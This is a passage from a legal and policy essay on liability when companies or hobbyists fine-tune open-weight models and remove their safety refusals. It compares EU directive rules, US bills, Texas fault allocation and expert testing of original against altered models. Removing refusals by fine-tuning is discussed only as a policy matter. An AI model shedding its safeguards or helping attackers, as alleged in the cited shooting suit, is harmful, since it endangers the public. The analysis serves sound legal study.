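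A developer could use both reasons, though the first is weaker for open-weight models because developers predict that people will remove refusals. A particular attack is still hard to predict. OpenAI makes a related argument in the Florida shooting litigation, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also denies liability for criminal use of factual information. A victim's widow has told the court that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

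OpenAI hosts ChatGPT, so claimants can argue that it should have noticed what the gunman was asking. The developer in the fourth case never sees the private user's conversations, so a claim that it ignored warning signs would be almost impossible. The victim would instead have to show that publishing the weights was itself unreasonable. As with a design claim, the victim would have the best chance if the model supplied rare biological knowledge that the developer could have filtered out cheaply.

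The hobbyist's victim faces the same difficulty if the stranger commits a crime, but not if the stranger has an accident while following the model's advice. The careless company's case may involve no crime. The company's failure to test is ordinary carelessness, which is less likely to break the causal link, especially if the developer knew that harmless fine-tuning could weaken refusals.

A victim might also accuse the developer of aiding and abetting the wrongdoer. The Florida court said in *Garcia* that this requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. It let the claim against Google continue because the plaintiff alleged that Google knew the app was defective and had tailored its services to Character Technologies. The court contrasted this with a 2023 Supreme Court case about terrorists who had used Twitter like everyone else. A developer that offers the same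 download to everyone is more like Twitter and normally knows nothing about the private user.

### Bills and statutes on modified models

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. A deployer, meaning a business or person that puts a system to use, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use.

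Such a law would remove the product dispute and would probably reach the deliberate company. Whether it reached the careless company would depend on what counted as substantial, because that company's fine-tuning was small but the effect on safety was not. Making the fine-tuner liable would not settle whether the developer had designed the original model badly.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, did almost the opposite, leaving responsibility for most modified versions with the original developer. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from "covered model derivatives", such as copies that others had fine-tuned. A fine-tuner would have taken over as developer only by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations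 and spending more than $10 million.

The fine-tuning run from the AI Act example, 10 million tokens on a 70-billion-parameter model, would have fallen short of that threshold by a factor of about seven million. If someone had used such a small run to remove a covered model's refusals, the original developer would have remained responsible for the result. The European Commission's guidelines leave that point unclear. But SB 1047 would have applied only to the largest models and to disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. None of the four cases involves harm on that scale.

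Under Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, an "intentional and substantial modification" was a deliberate change to an AI system that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Anyone who made such a change took on a developer's duties. Removing a model's refusals would not meet that definition unless it also created such a risk. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the act, so injured people could not sue under it.

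California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, helps the victims more directly. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The careless company therefore could not escape liability by saying the chatbot acted on its own. The law leaves other defences intact, so a developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the injury or that someone else's change caused it.

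Williams and colleagues suggest that policymakers could clarify how existing tort law applies to fine-tuners instead of regulating them directly. This would keep regulation narrow, but they warn that it may not be enough to deal with the risks.

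## Proving the cause and dividing the loss

A victim who sues over a fine-tuned model has to show where its dangerous behaviour came from. This is easier for open-weight models than for most software, because anyone can keep an exact copy of the original and test it beside the altered version.

### Comparing the original and the altered model

Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests on the original and fine-tuned models and comparing the results. They would hold the original provider liable if the original model produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases. If it does not, they would hold only the fine-tuner liable. Both may be liable if both contributed, for example if the fine-tuner made an existing risk worse.

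They don't turn the difference into a percentage, but an expert witness could. Suppose the expert sends the same 1,000 dangerous requests to each model. In this invented example, the original gives 20 dangerous answers and the altered model gives 600. If the altered model would have given 20 of those answers even without fine-tuning, the change accounts for the other 580:

share due to the change = (600 − 20) ÷ 600 ≈ 97%

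If the original had given 200 dangerous answers, the share would be (600 − 200) ÷ 600, or about 67%.

Hacker and Holweg give no threshold for "statistically significant". Twenty dangerous answers in 1,000 is a low rate, but too many to attribute to chance. On a strict reading, the developer could therefore be liable even in the 97% example.

These percentages describe many answers, but a single answer may have hurt the victim. The expert should also send the victim's request to both models many times, because a model can respond differently to the same words. If the original model refused all 1,000 times and the altered model complied 900 times, the fine-tuning almost certainly explains the answer the victim received.

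To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, the expert should put the original weights into the company's own chatbot and leave everything else unchanged, including the instructions, documents and filters, because those parts can also cause harm. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a system that endangers workers because it searches outdated maintenance documents, a fault unrelated to fine-tuning.

### What the comparison leaves out

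The result depends heavily on which requests the expert chooses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the altered model gives 600 dangerous answers per 1,000 requests about household chemicals and 600 per 1,000 about explosives, while the original model gives 300 and 10. The share of dangerous answers due to the change is 50% for household chemicals and 98% for explosives, and an expert could produce almost any figure in between by mixing the two kinds of request. A court should prefer requests that resemble the victim's. It should also find out who or what judged the answers, since different AI graders can give different results.

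A more serious problem is that the comparison measures lost refusals and ignores where the dangerous knowledge came from. If the developer had trained a version of its model without that knowledge, the same fine-tuning might have made it give only 30 usable dangerous answers instead of 600. By the same arithmetic, 95% of the dangerous answers would then depend on the developer's choice of training data. The two figures, 97% and 95%, add up to far more than 100% because most of the answers required both the knowledge and the loss of refusals, so neither figure is a share of the blame.

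In the examples where Hacker and Holweg clear the original provider, they assume that it no longer controlled the modified model and had instructed users adequately.

### Disclosure and the records a party needs

The original weights are usually public, but the altered ones may exist only on the fine-tuner's computers. Under Article 9 of the European Union directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate. A trade secret doesn't block disclosure, but the court can limit who sees it. The defendant can also request evidence from the claimant, such as the victim's full conversation with the chatbot.

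A defendant may have to do more than hand over raw files. Recital 42 of the European Union directive extends the disclosure duty to documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying evidence, and a court can require the evidence to be presented in a way that is easy to understand. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond the country's existing rules. The firm also warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU countries, so a developer might have to disclose its own lawyers' memo about how easily users could remove the model's refusals.

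To repeat the comparison, an expert would need:

- the exact version of the original weights, ideally identified by a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does;
- every altered version that the fine-tuner supplied, with dates;
- the training data and settings;
- the instructions, filters and documents used with the model;
- a log of the conversation that led to the injury, showing which version answered.

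A company that fine-tunes its chatbot every week may not know which version gave a dangerous answer. Hacker and Holweg advise companies to keep an inventory of their AI systems and an audit trail. Such records may also help a fine-tuner show that the original model had the same fault.

If the company has deleted the altered weights, it can argue that they are no longer at its disposal and that it has not breached its duty to disclose them. The victim would then have to reconstruct the model from the training data, if that data still exists, or rely on other evidence.

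Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models. If a provider did not deposit its model, a court would presume the provider liable unless the provider showed that the model did not produce the harmful output. They accept that this presumption would need new legislation. The repository would add little for open-weight models, whose originals are already available. Their second proposal, a voluntary registry of modified models, would be more useful, but a company that had deliberately removed a model's refusals would be unlikely to register.

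### Presumptions of defect and causation

Article 10 of the directive eases the claimant's burden of proof with several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut.

A court presumes that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, or if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Under Recital 46, the second condition covers products that lack legally required logging. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but not for ordinary chatbots.

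An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use also creates a presumption of defect. The directive's example is an exploding glass bottle. A customer-service chatbot that tells someone to mix bleach with acid might qualify, though the company could reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The deliberate company's model has not malfunctioned, because it does what its maker intended.

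Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. Under Recital 47, courts judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and few exist yet for fine-tuned models.

The presumption most relevant to AI is in Article 10(4). It applies if proving the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult, particularly because of technical complexity, even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and cases where the claimant would have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The claimant must argue, but need not prove, that the difficulties are excessive. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding versions of this condition, which may conflict with the directive.

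A developer could argue that open weights make Article 10(4) unnecessary because the claimant's expert can run both models. This argument is fair if the altered weights are available and the dispute is about whether fine-tuning weakened the refusals. It is much weaker if the claimant has to show that a different training method would have prevented the injury, because testing that could require training a new model.

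The presumptions also apply to each defendant's product separately. Evidence that the fine-tuned chatbot was probably defective doesn't show that the developer's original weights were. None of the presumptions helps a victim prove which model a criminal used.

### The developer as maker of a component

When a company builds weights into a chatbot, the victim may be able to claim from the developer as well as the company. Article 8(1)(b) makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the finished product defective and was integrated within the control of the finished product's manufacturer. The careless company chose the weights and built them into its own chatbot, so the second condition is met even though the developer had lost control of them.

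Wagner explains that component makers are liable only for their own component, including how it interacts with the finished product. The parties would probably disagree about what counts as the component. If it is the fine-tuned model, the company arguably made it. If it is the original weights, the developer made it, but the victim must show that those weights were defective, for instance because the model's refusals were too fragile.

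Under Article 11(1)(f), the developer is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to that product's design or to instructions from its manufacturer. For example, if a company fits a small car's brakes to a heavy lorry, the brake maker can blame the lorry's design. The developer would likewise argue that the choice of fine-tuning data was part of the chatbot's design.

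This defence fits the deliberate company's case, because that company designed its product not to refuse. The careless company's victim could answer that a sound model's refusals should survive ordinary business training. An expert could test this by fine-tuning a more durable model, if one exists, on the same data and checking whether it still refuses. The part about instructions rarely matters for downloaded weights, because the company gives the developer none, but it could matter if the company paid the developer to fine-tune the model to a specification.

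### Joint liability and recourse

If the developer and the fine-tuner are both liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the full amount from either. Under Article 14, whoever pays can seek a contribution from the other, but national law decides how much.

Suppose the damages are €1 million and the comparison attributes 67% of the dangerous answers to the careless company's fine-tuning. If the developer paid the victim, it might ask the company for €670,000. Hacker and Holweg consider the comparison crucial for settling claims between the two businesses, but the directive does not require a court to divide the loss in this proportion. They do not divide it this way in their own example, in which a fine-tuned insurance chatbot discriminates because the original model already did. They would let the fine-tuner recover everything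 it paid from the original provider.

Small software makers can protect themselves against such claims by contract. Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds software into its product cannot seek recourse from the software's maker if it waived that right by contract and the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it marketed the software. EU rules define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards those limits, so a small laboratory owned by a technology group would probably not qualify. A start-up that qualified at release would keep the protection after it grew.

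A small developer could try to put the waiver in its open-weight licence. National law may determine whether downloading a file forms a contract, and a general disclaimer of liability might not be specific enough. The waiver never binds the victim, who can still claim the full amount from the small developer.

### Percentages of fault in Texas

American juries often divide responsibility into percentages, as they did in several of the machine-guard cases. The effect of those percentages varies by state. Under the Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a defendant normally pays only its own percentage of the damages, but a defendant more than 50% responsible is jointly and severally liable for all the recoverable damages. A victim who is more than 50% responsible recovers nothing. Other states use different thresholds, and some keep full joint and several liability.

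The following table assumes damages of 1 million euros or dollars and a victim who is not at fault. For Texas, it also assumes that a jury finds the developer 20% responsible and the company 80%.

| | Directive, both liable | Directive, only the company liable | Texas, both liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company can pay | Full amount from either | Full amount from the company | Full amount from the company, or up to 200,000 of it from the developer |
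| Company cannot pay | Full amount from the developer | Nothing | 200,000 from the developer |

If the Texas jury raised the developer's share to 51%, the developer could have to pay the whole million. Lawyers would therefore argue hardest over whether the developer's share exceeds 50%. A developer would want to show the jury a figure such as 97%, and the victim's lawyer would have to explain why that figure doesn't measure blame.

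Texas also lets a defendant ask the jury to assign a percentage of responsibility to someone the victim hasn't sued. This doesn't make that person liable. If a jury assigns 80% to a known hobbyist who lives abroad and cannot be made to pay, the victim bears that part of the loss. Under the directive, by contrast, a third party's conduct doesn't reduce what a liable developer owes the victim.

The rule is stricter for unknown people. A defendant can designate a "John Doe" only if it alleges, within 60 days of filing its first answer to the lawsuit, that the unknown person committed a crime that helped cause the injury. The facts alleged must make the crime reasonably probable. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas enforced these requirements in *In re Chitkara* (2024). According to Carroll's *Designating an Unknown Person as a Responsible Third Party*, the defendants had blamed an unknown person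 without alleging criminal conduct or giving all the identifying characteristics. The court refused to let them correct this later because that would undermine the deadline.

An anonymous hobbyist who removes a model's refusals may not have committed a crime, so the developer might be unable to designate that person. The developer could more easily designate an unidentified person who used the altered model in an attack. If that person instead caused the harm by accident, the jury might have to divide responsibility among fewer people, which could push the developer's share above 50%.

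### Fine-tuners who are abroad or anonymous

When a manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8(1)(c) of the directive makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative liable alongside it. If neither exists in the EU, a fulfilment service provider can be liable in their place.

Suppose an American company removes a model's refusals and a German firm is the first to sell the modified model in the EU. The German firm is the importer, so a victim can claim the full amount from it without suing in the United States. Wagner points out that the victim still depends on the importer being able to pay. If the American company sells downloads directly to European customers, there may be no importer. If it sells only outside the EU and a buyer brings the model in, Wagner reads the directive as not applying.

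An authorised representative needs a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. The AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint one, but exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk. Claimants will therefore have no representative to sue over many open-weight models.

A fulfilment service provider offers at least two of four services: warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. A victim might compare storing and transmitting a weights file to warehousing and dispatching. But these terms come from rules designed for parcels, and a court could easily decide that they don't fit downloads.

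Anonymity is harder to overcome, and the ten-year limit on claims keeps running while the victim searches for the fine-tuner. Meanwhile, the victim may be able to claim against the model's distributor. Under Article 8(3), a distributor is liable if no responsible business in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. Wagner argues that naming a supplier outside the EU should not be enough to avoid liability. According to Reed Smith, Denmark also plans to keep its own rule that a distributor must prove it did not make the product dangerous.

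### Sites that host models

A site such as Hugging Face might be a distributor, an intermediary or neither, depending on what it does with a model. Only storing the hobbyist's free upload is unlikely to make the site liable under the directive. If the site runs the altered model on its own servers for a fee, it is supplying a product commercially and looks much more like a distributor. It might also be a manufacturer if it offers the model under its own name.

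Article 8(4) extends the distributor rule to platforms that appear to be supplying the product themselves or through a trader they control. An app store that offered an anonymous company's altered chatbot under the store's own branding could therefore be liable if it failed to identify a responsible business or the store's supplier in time, and a username is unlikely to be enough.

Some American courts have gone further. In *Loomis v. Amazon.com* (2021), a California appeals court ruled that Amazon could face product liability for goods that another company sold through its marketplace. Wagner sees the appeal of a simple rule but doubts that a marketplace is always best placed to prevent accidents. A model host would also point out that it sold nothing and could invoke Section 230.

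National law in Europe offers another route. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg apply the same principle to those who make generative models publicly accessible. A host that ignored repeated reports about the hobbyist's file could face a similar claim, although the Google case concerned reputation, not physical injury. The victim would also have to show that removing the file would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if copies were available elsewhere.

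Hacker and Holweg warn that proving fault along a complex supply chain can be impossible for an individual. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new rules to replace the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argues that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

Article 8(5) allows, but does not require, EU countries to compensate victims when nobody liable under the directive can be found or can pay. They can use existing schemes for particular sectors or set up new ones, preferably without public money. Even a country that does this might exclude someone harmed by a hobbyist's model, because the article covers only damage caused by defective products, and a model that a private individual uploads for free may fall outside the directive.

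## Who should carry the cost of removed safeguards

Under current law, someone hurt with the help of the hobbyist's altered model may find that nobody both owes them compensation and can pay it. Legal scholars, campaigners and investors disagree about who should bear such losses. Some would make whoever changed the model pay, and others the developer that published it. Others would divide the cost, or would have governments clarify existing law before adding new duties.

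### The party in control

The case for making the fine-tuner pay rests on Wagner's principle that liability should follow control over the risk. A fine-tuner chooses the training data, can test the altered model, and can decide not to supply it. The developer can do none of this for a copy it doesn't know about. If the developer always paid for the fine-tuner's choices, the fine-tuner would also have less reason to be careful.

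Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web software project Drupal, defends a broader version of the principle in *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on dri.es. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, but the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws. Buytaert would divide responsibility for AI similarly. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, hosting sites for a file's origin and integrity, companies for how they deploy their products, and users for deliberate misuse.

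On this view, several parties can be responsible for one injury. Buytaert points out that in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The essay therefore doesn't support a rule that the fine-tuner alone pays.

Developers of open-weight models lack control over them because they gave it up by publishing the weights. If only the fine-tuner were liable, a developer could reduce its legal risk by publishing a dangerous model instead of hosting it, even though hosting would let it monitor users and withdraw the model.

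### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

Economists often recommend placing liability on the "least cost avoider", which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defines as the party that can prevent or reduce the harm most cheaply. Who that is depends on the precaution:

- The deliberate company and the hobbyist could have left the refusals in place, which costs nothing.
- The careless company could have tested the refusals after fine-tuning and repaired any loss.
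- The developer could have filtered rare, dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which would have protected the public from every later version of the model.

The case for making the developer carry the cost is stronger when it can take one precaution that replaces many by the companies fine-tuning its model. Suppose 10,000 companies fine-tune a model and each spends €1,000 testing and repairing its refusals, for a total of €10 million. If the developer could spend €2 million to make the refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning, it would be cheaper to make the developer responsible. These figures are invented, and the €2 million may be unrealistic, since defences that protect one model well have done little for another.

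The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) objects to holding developers liable for their users' misconduct. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the firm argues that a developer trying to bring the risk close to zero might refuse whole categories of request or give only generic answers, which would make the model much less useful. It acknowledges that developer liability has intuitive appeal because developers control the design and users cannot rewrite a model's weights. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in limiting their liability.

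The objection is strong, but it depends on the model being hosted. Fine-tuners can change open weights, so it is less clear that holding the developer liable is the least costly option. Training the model to refuse more kinds of requests would also help little if fine-tuners could remove those refusals just as easily.

### Fine-tuners who cannot pay

Even if the fine-tuner could prevent the harm most cheaply, liability gives it little reason to do so if it has nothing to lose. Suppose a test costs €2,000 and lowers the chance of a €1 million injury from 1% to 0.5%:

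- **Benefit to the public:** 0.5% × €1,000,000 = €5,000, so the test is worth its cost.
- **Benefit to a company with €100,000 in assets:** 0.5% × €100,000 = €500, because the company cannot lose more than it has.

The company saves money by skipping the test, and if someone is hurt, the victim loses up to €900,000. A hobbyist who expects to stay anonymous has even less reason to take care.

Insurance could reduce both problems. An insurer would compensate the victim and could charge less to companies that test their models. But a small company may not buy insurance unless the law requires it, and an anonymous hobbyist almost certainly won't. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are few for fine-tuned models.

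A large developer can usually pay, and it can spread the cost over its customers, as Traynor argued about manufacturers in 1944. This reason for making developers pay doesn't apply to all of them. A university laboratory may have too few assets to cover a large claim, and a court judgment against a foreign developer such as China's DeepSeek may be hard to enforce.

### Proposals to make the developer pay

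The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, set out an early version of developer liability in its response to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) recommended strict liability for general-purpose AI, including non-commercial open-source systems. Victims could have recovered their full loss from any of the companies involved.

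The main argument was that developers know how they trained and tested a model, while victims and the small companies that build on it usually don't. Developers also used their contracts to pass on the risk. All five that Fernandez examined disclaimed liability for most kinds of damage, and four limited what they would pay to $200 or less, or to the price the user had paid.

Another argument for strict liability was that under negligence law, a developer that takes reasonable care isn't liable for the harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to release fewer risky models. Strict liability would give it one by making it pay for that harm.

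The institute has since drafted two model bills for US states. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would classify highly capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could avoid that status only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as a substantial alteration, nor would a change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable".

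This exception would almost never help the developer in the four cases, because developers know that people fine-tune open weights and remove refusals. The victim would still have to prove a defect, and the court would then have to consider whether the refusals were reasonably robust against fine-tuning and whether the developer had tested that before release.

The fine-tuner would also be liable under Tsalidis's product liability bill, which makes deployers jointly and severally liable for harm they helped cause. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses such a model or makes it available, so the term covers both companies, the hobbyist and the private user. Under the literal reading of the EU directive, by contrast, a developer's prediction that people will remove refusals can protect the fine-tuner who removes them.

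The second bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would impose strict liability without proof of a defect, but only for disasters such as those causing 100 or more deaths or over $1 billion in property damage. A developer that published weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any model derived from them within five years. The bill covers developers that used more than about 10²⁶ operations in a training run and exempts universities and most fine-tuners. The stated reason is that no victim or downstream company could absorb or insure against losses on that scale.

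None of the four cases involves a catastrophe, but the private user's case would if it had hundreds of victims. The developer would then have to pay even if it had filtered its data carefully and tested the model thoroughly. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu objects to this kind of rule, arguing that labelling an activity "high-risk" does not by itself justify strict liability. Wu would keep fault as the general basis for liability because it lets courts examine what each party did.

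The case for strict liability is stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary injuries, since a fine-tuner could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. But a developer might not be able to pay either, and a company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has the same weak incentive as the small company above. Neither bill requires developers to carry insurance.

### Sharing responsibility by degree of change

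Hacker and Holweg would match each party's duties to the size and risk of its change. At present, a fine-tuner either becomes a model provider under the AI Act or has no duties concerning the model. They propose two intermediate tracks and would use their compute-and-consequence test to choose between them. A company making a substantial modification would have to evaluate the risks before release, while one making a minor modification would only have to analyse the possible consequences, document its work and comply with ordinary tort law.

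Under the proposed joint testing plan, the developer would test the original model in general conditions, and the fine-tuner would test the modified model in its intended setting. Small companies could follow simpler procedures but would owe victims the same compensation as large ones.

The deliberate company would normally be on the stricter track, but the careless one could easily end up on the lighter track, which requires no test before sale. Requiring every commercial fine-tuner to briefly check whether its model still refuses harmful requests would close that gap at little cost.

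Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, criticises existing law for treating fine-tuning as ordinary use. In Zhang's view, fine-tuning is "capability reconfiguration", because it changes how a model behaves, what risks it poses and where it can safely be used. The proposed liability regime has five elements:

1. Liability depends on a party's ability to control the model.
2. The fine-tuner has a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process.
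3. Separate liability rules apply to data.
4. An objective standard determines whether an expansion of the model's capabilities was foreseeable.
5. Fine-tuners must disclose risks and keep records.

The duty of care would work well in the careless company's case, because the company could not excuse itself by saying it never thought about refusals. The record-keeping duty would help the victim prove what happened.

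Neither proposal does much about hobbyists, who can ignore Hacker and Holweg's voluntary register of modified models and may keep no records. Dividing responsibility more precisely also doesn't help a victim if the party with the largest share cannot pay. a16z wants each defendant to pay only its own share, because start-ups could otherwise face large judgments for harm they only partly caused. Fernandez and Tsalidis favour joint liability, so that if one defendant is insolvent, the others bear the loss instead of the victim. Joint liability is easier to defend when the developer is large and can recover part of what it pays from the fine-tuner.

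### Clarifying tort law first

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI consider relying on tort law instead of new regulation. Courts can deal with dangers that legislators didn't predict, and fine-tuners pay only when someone is hurt. Lawmakers could also make claims easier, for instance by presuming that a particular party was responsible.

But tort law develops slowly, and claimants often lack the information to prove that a developer or fine-tuner was careless. Williams and colleagues therefore prefer to start with voluntary guidance and rules for developers. Governments would then investigate whether harms came from modified models before placing duties on fine-tuners. One criterion they suggest for these duties is whether the fine-tuner intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to safeguards, which would probably exempt the careless company.

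Guidance could still affect that company, because courts might use it to decide what reasonable care requires. If official guidance for fine-tuners included retesting refusals, a company that hadn't done so would find it harder to defend itself. Many rules for developers would work less well. Williams and colleagues accept that much of what regulators might ask of a developer, such as monitoring modifications and revoking access, is impractical for open weights.

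Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability after the event inadequate on its own and "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern the most advanced AI. Ramakrishnan wants a regulator or neutral experts to check that developers investigate their models' risks properly. Liability can discourage developers from investigating, since a victim can use a developer's own test results against it.

a16z would address this by not increasing a developer's liability when it tries to anticipate harmful uses. Tsalidis's product liability bill would instead require developers to keep their test records for at least six years, and would let courts draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. The second approach is more useful to victims, because under the first a developer could run the tests, ignore the results and still receive protection.

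### Whether liability would end open release

a16z argues that developers will be less likely to publish their models if they must pay for other people's misuse. It proposes a presumption that the user is liable for unlawful activity, which a victim could overcome by showing, for example, that the developer had designed the product for wrongdoing. It also suggests limits on damages and a deadline for claims after a model's release.

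The presumption suits the case of the private user, who deliberately hurts someone. It does not clearly settle the case of the careless company's customer, who did nothing unlawful and received a dangerous answer. The firm also does not estimate how many developers would stop publishing. The EU directive may soon provide some evidence, once it applies to new commercial releases.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if open release ended, most countries could lose the ability to adapt existing models to local needs. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, so most cannot train a leading model, but they can adapt an open-weight one on ordinary servers. Gomes also argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users will move to informal channels and foreign providers that are harder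 to oversee.

That argument is about restricting access, not liability. Gomes in fact recommends that commercial distributors of open-weight models bear proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harm, and accepts that liability does little about non-commercial misuse. Gomes also cites a proposal from the R Street Institute, another think tank, to protect developers of lower-risk open models from some claims. Such a rule could expose developers of the most dangerous models to liability without discouraging a small laboratory from publishing a translation model.

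Liability could still shift activity abroad. If American developers stopped publishing weights but Chinese developers continued, fine-tuners could use the Chinese models, and American victims might have fewer defendants they could reach.

### The facts behind the disagreement

Much of this dispute depends on whether developers can make safeguards durable at a reasonable cost. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* reports that participants in an April 2024 workshop listed durable safeguards among the measures developers could adopt, but marked the idea as one that merited exploration. Researchers are still looking for a way to make refusals durable.

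Charging developers for removed refusals would therefore do little at present to improve refusals. It would mainly affect whether developers publish their models and who pays afterwards. It could already encourage developers to filter rare biological knowledge out of their training data. A cheap and reliable way to protect refusals would greatly strengthen the case for charging developers in all four cases.

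How well the proposals work also depends on who causes most of the harm. Making fine-tuners pay would compensate most victims if the harm comes mostly from companies with assets or insurance, but would leave most victims with nothing if it comes mostly from anonymous individuals. The investigations that Williams and colleagues recommend could help show which is the case, provided they recorded who had modified each model and whether that person or company could pay.

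Evidence about the overall effect of open release is also limited. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic benefits of advanced open-weight models and had to rely on evidence from related fields. They cite an estimate that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU economy, but it covers far more than AI. They had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse by July 2025, but warned against treating this as proof of safety.

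A year later, Buytaert had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that made catastrophic harm much easier, but expected one eventually. Buytaert would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make such harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The same comparison would help in setting liability. If a criminal could have got equally good help from a search engine or an older model, making the developer pay would compensate the victim but prevent little harm. If the help was available only from the new model, publishing it made a real difference, and only the developer could have decided not to.
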